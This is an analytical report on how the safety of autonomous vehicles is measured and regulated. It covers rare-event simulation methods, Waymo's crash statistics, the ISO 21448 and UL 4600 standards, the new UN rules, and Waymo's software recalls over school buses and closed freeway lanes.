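In 1,000 simulated trips there would be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct. About 570 of these trips give the same precision as 3 million ordinary ones. But the engineer has to know the real probability of a cut-in. If cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 1,000, instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many trips the computer runs.

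Long scenes with many vehicles cause a different problem. The weight of a whole scene is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. Suppose drivers make some manoeuvre 10 per cent of the time and the simulator raises that to 20 per cent. The ratio is 0.5 when the manoeuvre happens and 1.125 when it doesn't. Its average is 1, as it should be, but its mean square is 1.0625, and for independent decisions the mean squares multiply:

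| Decisions changed | Mean square of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 100 | About 430 |
| 800 | About 10²¹ |

Eight vehicles that each make ten decisions a second make 800 decisions in ten seconds. By then, nearly every simulated scene has a weight close to zero, and a tiny number have enormous weights. The estimate is still right on average, but a realistic number of runs would almost never include the scenes with enormous weights, so the estimate would usually be far too low.

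### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) solves this by changing very few decisions. The surrounding traffic behaves normally until a dangerous moment, when one vehicle may make an adversarial move with a probability set by a neural network. Each unchanged decision has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the variance.

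The network first has to learn when an attack is worthwhile, and crashes are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to teach it. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical states from its training data. At each time step, a formula gives a deliberately high estimate of the chance that the tested car will crash within a short period, such as a second. If there is no significant danger, the program deletes that step and connects the critical steps on either side, so the reward at the end of a run goes only to decisions that could have affected the outcome. In one motorway task, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The network trained on the remainder learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

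These deletions affect only training. During a test, the car still drives through the uneventful stretches, and each crash counts according to its weight. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested software crashed in 0.32 per cent of runs, about 20,000 times its rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Weighting the crashes brought the estimate down to the ordinary rate.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent.

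| Test | Ordinary traffic | Dense method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

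This is the basis for the paper's claim of a 1,000- to 100,000-fold speed-up. On the tracks, a real Lincoln reacted to virtual vehicles, so the tests are little evidence of whether it would have detected real ones.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, they match those from ordinary simulated traffic. Whether they also match real driving depends on the traffic model, which the researchers built from recordings of real driving. The model covers road layouts and moving vehicles but not the weather, so the simulations never include a flooded street.

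The speed-up also applies only to dangers that the formula captures. If the car fails in a situation that counts as harmless under the formula, that failure comes up no more often than in ordinary traffic. If such a fault appears once in a million ordinary runs, 156 tests would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting estimate would look just as precise.

### Near misses as a stand-in for crashes

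Near misses are useful as training data, and they could also make safety easier to measure, since

crash rate = rate of dangerous encounters × share that end in a crash

A developer can track safety by counting dangerous encounters if the share that end in a crash stays constant, but that share may change. Suppose one software version has 1,000 dangerous encounters in a million miles, and one of them ends in a crash. An update halves the encounters but makes the car react later, so that one in 250 ends in a crash. The car now crashes twice in a million miles instead of once, despite having fewer dangerous encounters.

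Estimating a crash rate from near misses assumes that both have the same causes. This is reasonable for a car that follows others too closely, because that behavior causes both. It is less reasonable for a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, since most of its near misses may have other causes.

The usual measure is time to collision. Li and colleagues report that there is no agreed threshold for danger unless the time is very short, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They consider such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk.

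Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate the collision rate by extrapolating from the closest encounters. If a fleet records 1,000 encounters with a time margin below 2 seconds, 100 below 1.5 and 10 below 1, extending the trend to zero seconds gives an estimate of 0.1 collisions. Li and colleagues warn that this relies on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are hard to check. A crash caused by a failure to detect someone might not follow the trend.

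Some researchers favour learning from near misses because crashes alone provide too little information. SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. More recently, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) improved on simple risk thresholds in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, which trained a model of collision risk on ordinary driving, without any labelled crashes. On 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, the basic version of the model gave a median of 2.6 seconds' warning. This makes it promising as an alarm, but the result combines crashes with near-crashes, so it doesn't establish how many near misses correspond to one crash.

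### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its crashes with police-reported ones in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways. The ranges below are 95 per cent Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

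| Crashes involving | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The injury crashes divide up as follows, leaving out the smallest groups:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
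|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

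Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because a car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied reports from all the American operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were far less likely than human-driven cars to be the striking vehicle. Their ratio of striking to being struck was 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers.

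Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions, including 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for people driving recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

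The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (Poisson range about 60 to 76 per cent). The study is a preprint and relies on mileage and crash reports from the company.

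Results for single cities need more care because they rest on fewer miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 4 per cent above the human rate in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo itself reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. At the human rate, only about two such crashes would have been expected there, with a 15 per cent chance of none.

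Several biases could affect the overall comparison, but none seems large enough to reverse it. Waymo increases the human injury figure because people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's cars are also often empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Even if full cars would have doubled Waymo's injury crashes, there would still be 64 per cent fewer than expected. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent.

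The evidence is therefore conclusive for injuries of any severity, airbag crashes and serious injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, but not for deaths alone, which Waymo says it has too few miles to assess. At the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in about 3.4 deaths. This rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways. If there were no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate. A single death would raise it to about 1.75. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

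### Safer on average, worse in one situation

A car can have a low average crash rate and still fail every time it meets a particular rare situation. Suppose a situation comes up once in a billion miles, and Waymo's car always causes a serious injury in it, while human drivers do so 5 per cent of the time. The car is 20 times as dangerous as a human driver in that situation, but this adds only 0.001 serious-injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of about 0.01. The rate for human drivers is 0.21. There is also a 76 per cent chance that the situation never came up in Waymo's 271 million miles.

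Waymo argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenges people face. This holds for common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. With three serious crashes on record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the serious crash rate is about one per 35 million miles, so no single weakness can be causing such crashes more often than that. But the bound limits only how often a weakness does harm, so a car could still perform very badly in a situation that rarely arises.

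Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so the comparison omits collisions that a robotaxi causes between two other vehicles, and delays to ambulances like the one during the San Francisco power cut. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying it is "fair to say they have lower crash rates than humans" where they operate. The same page links to a report that Waymo had suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

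## What do safety standards require for dangers nobody has foreseen?

Safety standards require developers to search methodically for dangers, to justify the claim that few remain, and to keep looking for unforeseen ones once the cars are on the road, but no standard can identify the dangers a search missed. ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which deal most directly with the problem, let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and US federal law doesn't require developers to follow either one.

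### When every component works

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for electronic faults. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or a departure from the design intent, such as a camera losing power.

If low sun shines into a working camera and the network reads a red light as green, an engineer looking for a fault would find nothing to repair, though one could call the error a departure from the design intent. The camera meets its specification, and the network computes what its trained weights determine. The testing company UL Solutions confirms in *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the standard doesn't cover situational awareness or the intended functionality. Investigators also found no contributing fault in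 the Cruise crash.

ISO 26262 also relies on human drivers when it ranks hazards. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A life-threatening hazard that people can hardly control gets the strictest level, D, if the situation is common, but only the mildest, A, if it is very rare. The standard therefore also gives rare dangers less weight, but it does so in a written table that people can dispute. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is a problem for a car with nobody driving.

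### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It excludes component faults and cyberattacks but includes foreseeable misuse and remote assistance. It deals with failures to specify what the car should do and with the car's technical limitations, such as a camera that glare can dazzle. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns either kind of shortcoming into dangerous behaviour.

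The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car copes, and the developer knows it | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | Area 2: the developer knows the car may do harm | Area 3: the car may do harm, and nobody knows |

Analysis and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and design changes move them from area 2 to area 1. The developer repeats this until the remaining risk is reasonable. The sorting applies to only one version of the car, so a software update can move a scenario from area 1 back to area 3 without anyone noticing.

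### Low sun on a traffic light

Low sun is a well-known triggering condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists it as an example of a critical scenario, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla also covers glare. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a developer might apply ISO 21448 to low sun.

The hazard is that the car enters a junction on red and hits crossing traffic. Engineers then look for weaknesses in the planner, sensors and actuators that could cause this. They find that the camera can't distinguish a traffic light's colours when the sun is close behind the light, and that nobody specified what the planner should do when the colour is unknown.

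Next, they estimate the risk:

crashes per hour = red lights met in low sun per hour × chance of reading one as green × chance that running it causes a crash

If the car meets one such light every 25 hours, misreads one in 1,000, and crashes in one of every 50 cases where it runs the light, the result is

0.04 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.0000008

or one crash in 1.25 million hours. If the developer's limit for this hazard is one in 10 million hours, the risk is eight times too high.

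The engineers could add a camera with a shorter exposure or make the planner treat an unreadable light as red. The sun's position is predictable, so they could also keep the car off certain roads at certain times, which narrows its operational design domain. Each change can create a new hazard, which the engineers also have to analyse. For example, a car that stops at a green light it can't read may get hit from behind.

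Verification tests the known scenario. If nothing else changes, the misreading rate must fall to one in 8,000. By the rule used for clean driving records, the developer needs about 24,000 low-sun red lights without a misreading to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Encountering that many would take 600,000 hours of ordinary driving, so the engineers would use recordings, simulated glare and specially chosen routes. The evidence would be much weaker if all 24,000 tests came from the same 50 junctions.

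Engineers also use validation to look for hazardous scenarios that the analysis missed. Suppose a test car on a new route shows that sunlight from behind the car can make an unlit green lamp look lit. That scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the engineers repeat the process. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition, so this work also has to continue after release.

The process works well here because somebody thought of low sun at the start. If nobody names a condition, the developer has to rely on finding it through validation driving, which may never encounter it.

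### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe for a given use in a given environment. One claim might be that low sun doesn't make the car run red lights, with the 24,000 tests as evidence. Whoever writes the case defines what "safe" means and then has to show that the car meets that definition.

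UL 4600 also contains long lists of prompts about things a safety case may have left out. These prompts can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined, but they can stop one company from repeating another's omission. In 2023, Cruise robotaxis blocked a street in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. A prompt about losing contact with many cars at once would make the next developer explain what its cars would do.

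One prompt highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen say that the industry usually checks hazards one at a time. With a long tail, this check can be badly misleading, because hazards that each pass individually can add up to an unacceptable risk, as in Mobileye's example of 1,000 rare situations.

### How a surprise should count

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that check the safety case after release. One indicator could be the share of red lights that the car misreads in low sun. If the developer claimed one in 8,000 and the measured share is one in 2,000, the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed. The developer then has to correct the car or the safety case.

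A failure of a kind nobody expected should count for more, because it is also evidence that the search for hazards was poor. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that new kinds of dangerous failure appear once in 10 million miles, and otherwise believes they appear once in a million. Bayes' rule gives its confidence after the first million miles:

| New kinds of failure found | Confidence in the lower rate |
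|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 18% |

Repairing the two failures makes the car safer, but it doesn't restore the lost confidence, because the developer still doesn't know what else the search missed. To regain confidence, the developer would need a better search or many more miles without a surprise.

### Comparing the two standards

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Find triggering conditions and reduce the risk from them | Make a convincing case that the whole system is safe |
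| Harm considered | Injury to people | Also damage to property, animals and the environment |
| Unknown dangers at release | The remaining risk should already be reasonable | Considerable uncertainty may remain, so indicators must check the case |
| Who judges | The developer, by its own acceptance criteria | The author of the case, with an independent assessment |
| Numerical risk limit | None | None |

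Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 more thorough than ISO 21448 about unknown dangers, though Koopman isn't neutral, since he was a principal author of UL 4600. ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but assumes that the developer can find enough of the hazards beforehand. That may be impossible if Koopman's heavy-tail argument is right.

A second paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), points out that American carmakers have never had to follow their industry's own safety standards. Without a numerical limit, two companies could also follow the same standard and accept very different risks.

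### Newer standards and binding rules

ISO has published two further voluntary documents. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the existing standards to components that use AI and gives guidance on training data and on safety arguments for learned components. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are binding, and they are very precise about familiar dangers. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

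v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, that is 1.64 seconds. The car must also avoid a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, a brisk walk. If a child runs out faster than that and a collision is unavoidable, the car may try to reduce the harm instead, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

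For everything else, the manufacturer has to generate its own scenarios, which must cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. The values in these scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in databases, so a manufacturer can't excuse an omission merely because no recording shows the event. But the rule covers only situations that someone could reasonably have foreseen.

Even a rule for a foreseen event can fail if the car's software misidentifies what happened. After a crash, the European rules require the car to stop and carry out a manoeuvre to reach a safe stopped state. It may resume normal driving once its own checks, or an operator, confirm that it is safe. Cruise's taxi was attempting this kind of manoeuvre when it dragged the pedestrian.

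In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of matching texts under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws.

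Draft UN rules require manufacturers to show that their automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and a safety case, and must report serious events after release. The texts don't set a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Their main advance over the voluntary standards is that an approval authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case.

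Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although news reports described the rules as adopted. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they had six months to object. Blocking the regulation would require objections from more than a fifth of the parties, or at least 13 of the 62 reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. That seems unlikely, since the vote was unanimous.

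| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current, revision under way | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition current, revision under way | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | 2023 edition | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 | Published | Voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, since amended | Yes, for approval of fully automated vehicles |
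| UN Regulation No. 185 | Expected in force in January 2027 | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Approved in June 2026 | Only once a country puts it into law |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies to new models from July 2027 | Yes |

The official guidance on interpreting the UN rules is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*). The regulation could therefore take effect before manufacturers and authorities have agreed guidance on what counts as good evidence. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, 2026, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

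### How can anyone show that the unknown area is small?

A developer can't count the scenarios in area 3, but it can track how often new types still appear. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total events

An event whose type appears only once in the record would have been a surprise given all the others. The share of such events indicates how often future events will be of a type not yet recorded.

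Suppose a fleet records 10,000 dangerous encounters in 10 million miles, and 50 types have appeared only once. The next encounter has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a new type. At one encounter every 1,000 miles, the fleet should encounter a new type about every 200,000 miles.

This is better evidence than a long list of scenarios the car has passed, but it has the usual problem of deciding which encounters count as the same type. It also leaves out dangers the cars don't detect, and it may not hold in a new city. It doesn't measure severity either, and the unseen types could be much more dangerous than the familiar ones.

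A numerical target shows how much severity matters. A footnote in the 2022 text of the European rules suggests that one death per 10 million hours could be an acceptable overall risk when a system enters the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 mph, a car that meets a new type of surprise every 200,000 miles meets one every 8,000 hours. Even if the car never killed anyone in a familiar situation, it would meet the target only if no more than one in 1,250 of these surprises caused a death.

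The developer therefore also needs evidence of how the car responds to surprises. It could withhold some known types of scenario from training and test the car on them, as Zheng and colleagues did with two types. This would test how well the car generalises and how well its fallbacks work. But engineers can only withhold types they already know, and the unknown ones may be more unusual.

Restricting where and when the car drives also shrinks the unknown area, provided the car can detect when it has left its permitted conditions. Koopman and Widen give the example of a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or might not detect a person at all. The car would then have no signal that anything was unusual.

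### Is a lower average risk enough?

If nobody can list the unknown dangers, a regulator could ask whether the car causes less harm overall than human drivers. The European rules take roughly this approach, defining unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than manual driving in comparable conditions. A measure of overall harm includes harm from unforeseen dangers once they have occurred often enough to show up in the crash record.

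Koopman and Widen argue that self-driving cars must lower average risk, but that this is not enough. They imagine cars that halve total road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Many people would reject such cars, particularly if the manufacturer could fix the problem at reasonable cost.

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers can also mislead. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average human-driven car because of that feature, even if its self-driving software makes it less safe than the same car driven by a person. Road type affects the comparison too. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

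Koopman and Widen also objected that robotaxi companies, which were then claiming one to three million miles each, had driven too little to measure their average risk of deaths. The objection was strong at the time, but Waymo's record has since weakened it for outcomes other than deaths. A single faulty update could also cause many crashes at once, which a record of past driving wouldn't predict.

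Koopman and Widen's more basic objection would remain even with perfect data. An average of actual harm avoids implicit discounting, but they think it still leaves out who gets hurt and whether the car was negligent. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is still responsible, however many lives that driver has saved before.

They propose treating safety as a set of constraints. One could be a lower average risk, and another might be that no vulnerable group faces a higher risk than before. The second constraint could delay a car that would save many lives overall, and a regulator would have to choose the groups in advance. If a car were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 100 groups, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about five groups as worse off by chance.

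Constraints on behaviour avoid this statistical problem. For example, a rule could forbid a car that has hit someone from moving until it has established where that person is. Such a rule doesn't depend on crash statistics, and obeying it would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But someone has to think of the rule first, and most of the examples Koopman and Widen use to justify such constraints come from incidents that had already happened.

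## What do robotaxi recalls show about fixing rare failures?

Waymo's recalls show that a company can correct one cause of a dangerous behaviour without ending the behaviour. Its robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after one software fix, and drove into closed freeway lanes again after another. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much the fixes helped without knowing how many school buses and closed lanes the cars encounter.

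In a recall like this, Waymo itself reports a safety defect to NHTSA as the manufacturer. It owns all the affected cars and usually sends them new software, and none go back to a workshop. Waymo had finished the school-bus and hand-signal fixes before it filed those recalls, so a before-and-after comparison should use the date of the fix, not the recall date.

| Recall | Cars | Known incidents | Collisions | Remedy |
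|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | None | New software |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | None | New software, better information on planned closures, more remote assistance |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | None | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | At least 1 | At least 1 | New software |

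### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Georgia drove past a stopped bus that had students on one side and its stop arm out on the other. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought other incidents had probably occurred, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

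Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software feature keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known problems of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

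In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

School buses are common, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the problem. It came from a change to one part of the software that affected another. Replaying old school-bus encounters with the new release might have revealed it. Because updates can cause setbacks like this, ISO 21448's sorting of scenarios is valid for only one version of a car.

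Waymo sent out the fix between 5 and 17 November. It stops the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents reported by the Austin school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service.

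The incidents continued. By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, Austin had documented 23 of them with cameras mounted on the buses, Education Week (2026) reported. The NTSB is investigating events on 12 and 14 January, among others, and intends to issue safety recommendations. (Both agencies are also investigating a separate case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica that month.)

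On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully deployed.

The period after the fix is also much longer, which makes this less damning than it sounds. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and nearly 51 between the rollout and the query, or about 36 without school holidays. If few of the reported incidents came before 22 September and the rate per school week never changed, about 82 per cent of them would have happened after the fix.

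If the true share was just over half, the rate per school week fell by nearly 80 per cent. NHTSA's finding therefore shows that the cars still pass stopped school buses, but the fix may have made this less frequent.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in spring 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries.

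Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

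Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

In another incident, on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came upon a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold vehicles back. The car tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. A person can work out what the police want without having seen the manoeuvre before.

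California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV noted that the latest incidents followed the restrictions and corrective actions introduced after 18 May.

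Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It filed the new recall on 19 November. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The permanent remedy was still unfinished on 30 November, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described staying off freeways as the interim solution.

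### Police hand signals

The other recall filed on 19 November concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The article doesn't mention any injuries. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

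Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car may have started moving again after it lost sight of the officer. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar problem: it lost track of a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her. A human driver knows that an officer's signal to stop still applies when a bus blocks the officer's hand from view.

### How many cars did the recalls cover?

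The November recalls each covered 4,488 cars, and Wilkins also gives a figure of more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure from the June recall, probably repeated by mistake. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel, while Rivers says the November recalls covered both the fifth and sixth generations.

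These numbers count every car with the affected software, including cars that never made a mistake. Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the cars in the school-bus and June freeway recalls had the defect, though it knew of only a dozen citations in the first case and 13 freeway entries in the second. When all the cars run nearly the same software, they all share a flaw, even if it causes trouble only once in a million miles.

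### Which part of the system failed?

It isn't public whether these failures came mainly from perception, a learned driving policy or hand-written rules. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank on NHTSA's form in both the school-bus and the June freeway filings, and its explanations elsewhere in the forms are too general to settle the question.

When a car fails to "recognize" a construction zone, its perception system may have missed the cones, it may have detected every cone without working out that the lane was closed, or a hand-written rule may have required more cones than were there. Developers could correct the first problem with more labelled images, but not the third.

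The school-bus filing is more informative because Waymo traces the failure to a change in prediction combined with a feature meant to keep traffic moving. But Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether engineers wrote that feature as a rule or the system learned it.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded, possibly impassable lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars detected the danger but didn't respond strongly enough. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that the interim remedy was to restrict driving in bad weather and update the cars' maps.

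In the school-bus and freeway filings, Waymo says that its software wrongly prioritized getting out of a bus's way over waiting for children, and could prioritize avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. If those priorities emerged from training, they could be examples of implicit discounting. If engineers wrote them, the cars still gave a serious danger too little weight, but not because of how they learned from data.

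### Why might a failure come back?

Repeated incidents could mean that a fix didn't generalise, that the cars encountered the situation more often, or that people reported more of what happened. The number of reports can't distinguish between these explanations. In this invented example, it is the same in every row:

| | Encounters with stopped buses | Illegal passes | Share reported | Reports | Passes per 1,000 encounters |
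|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| Fix did nothing | 10,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| Fix halved the rate, encounters doubled | 20,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 2 |
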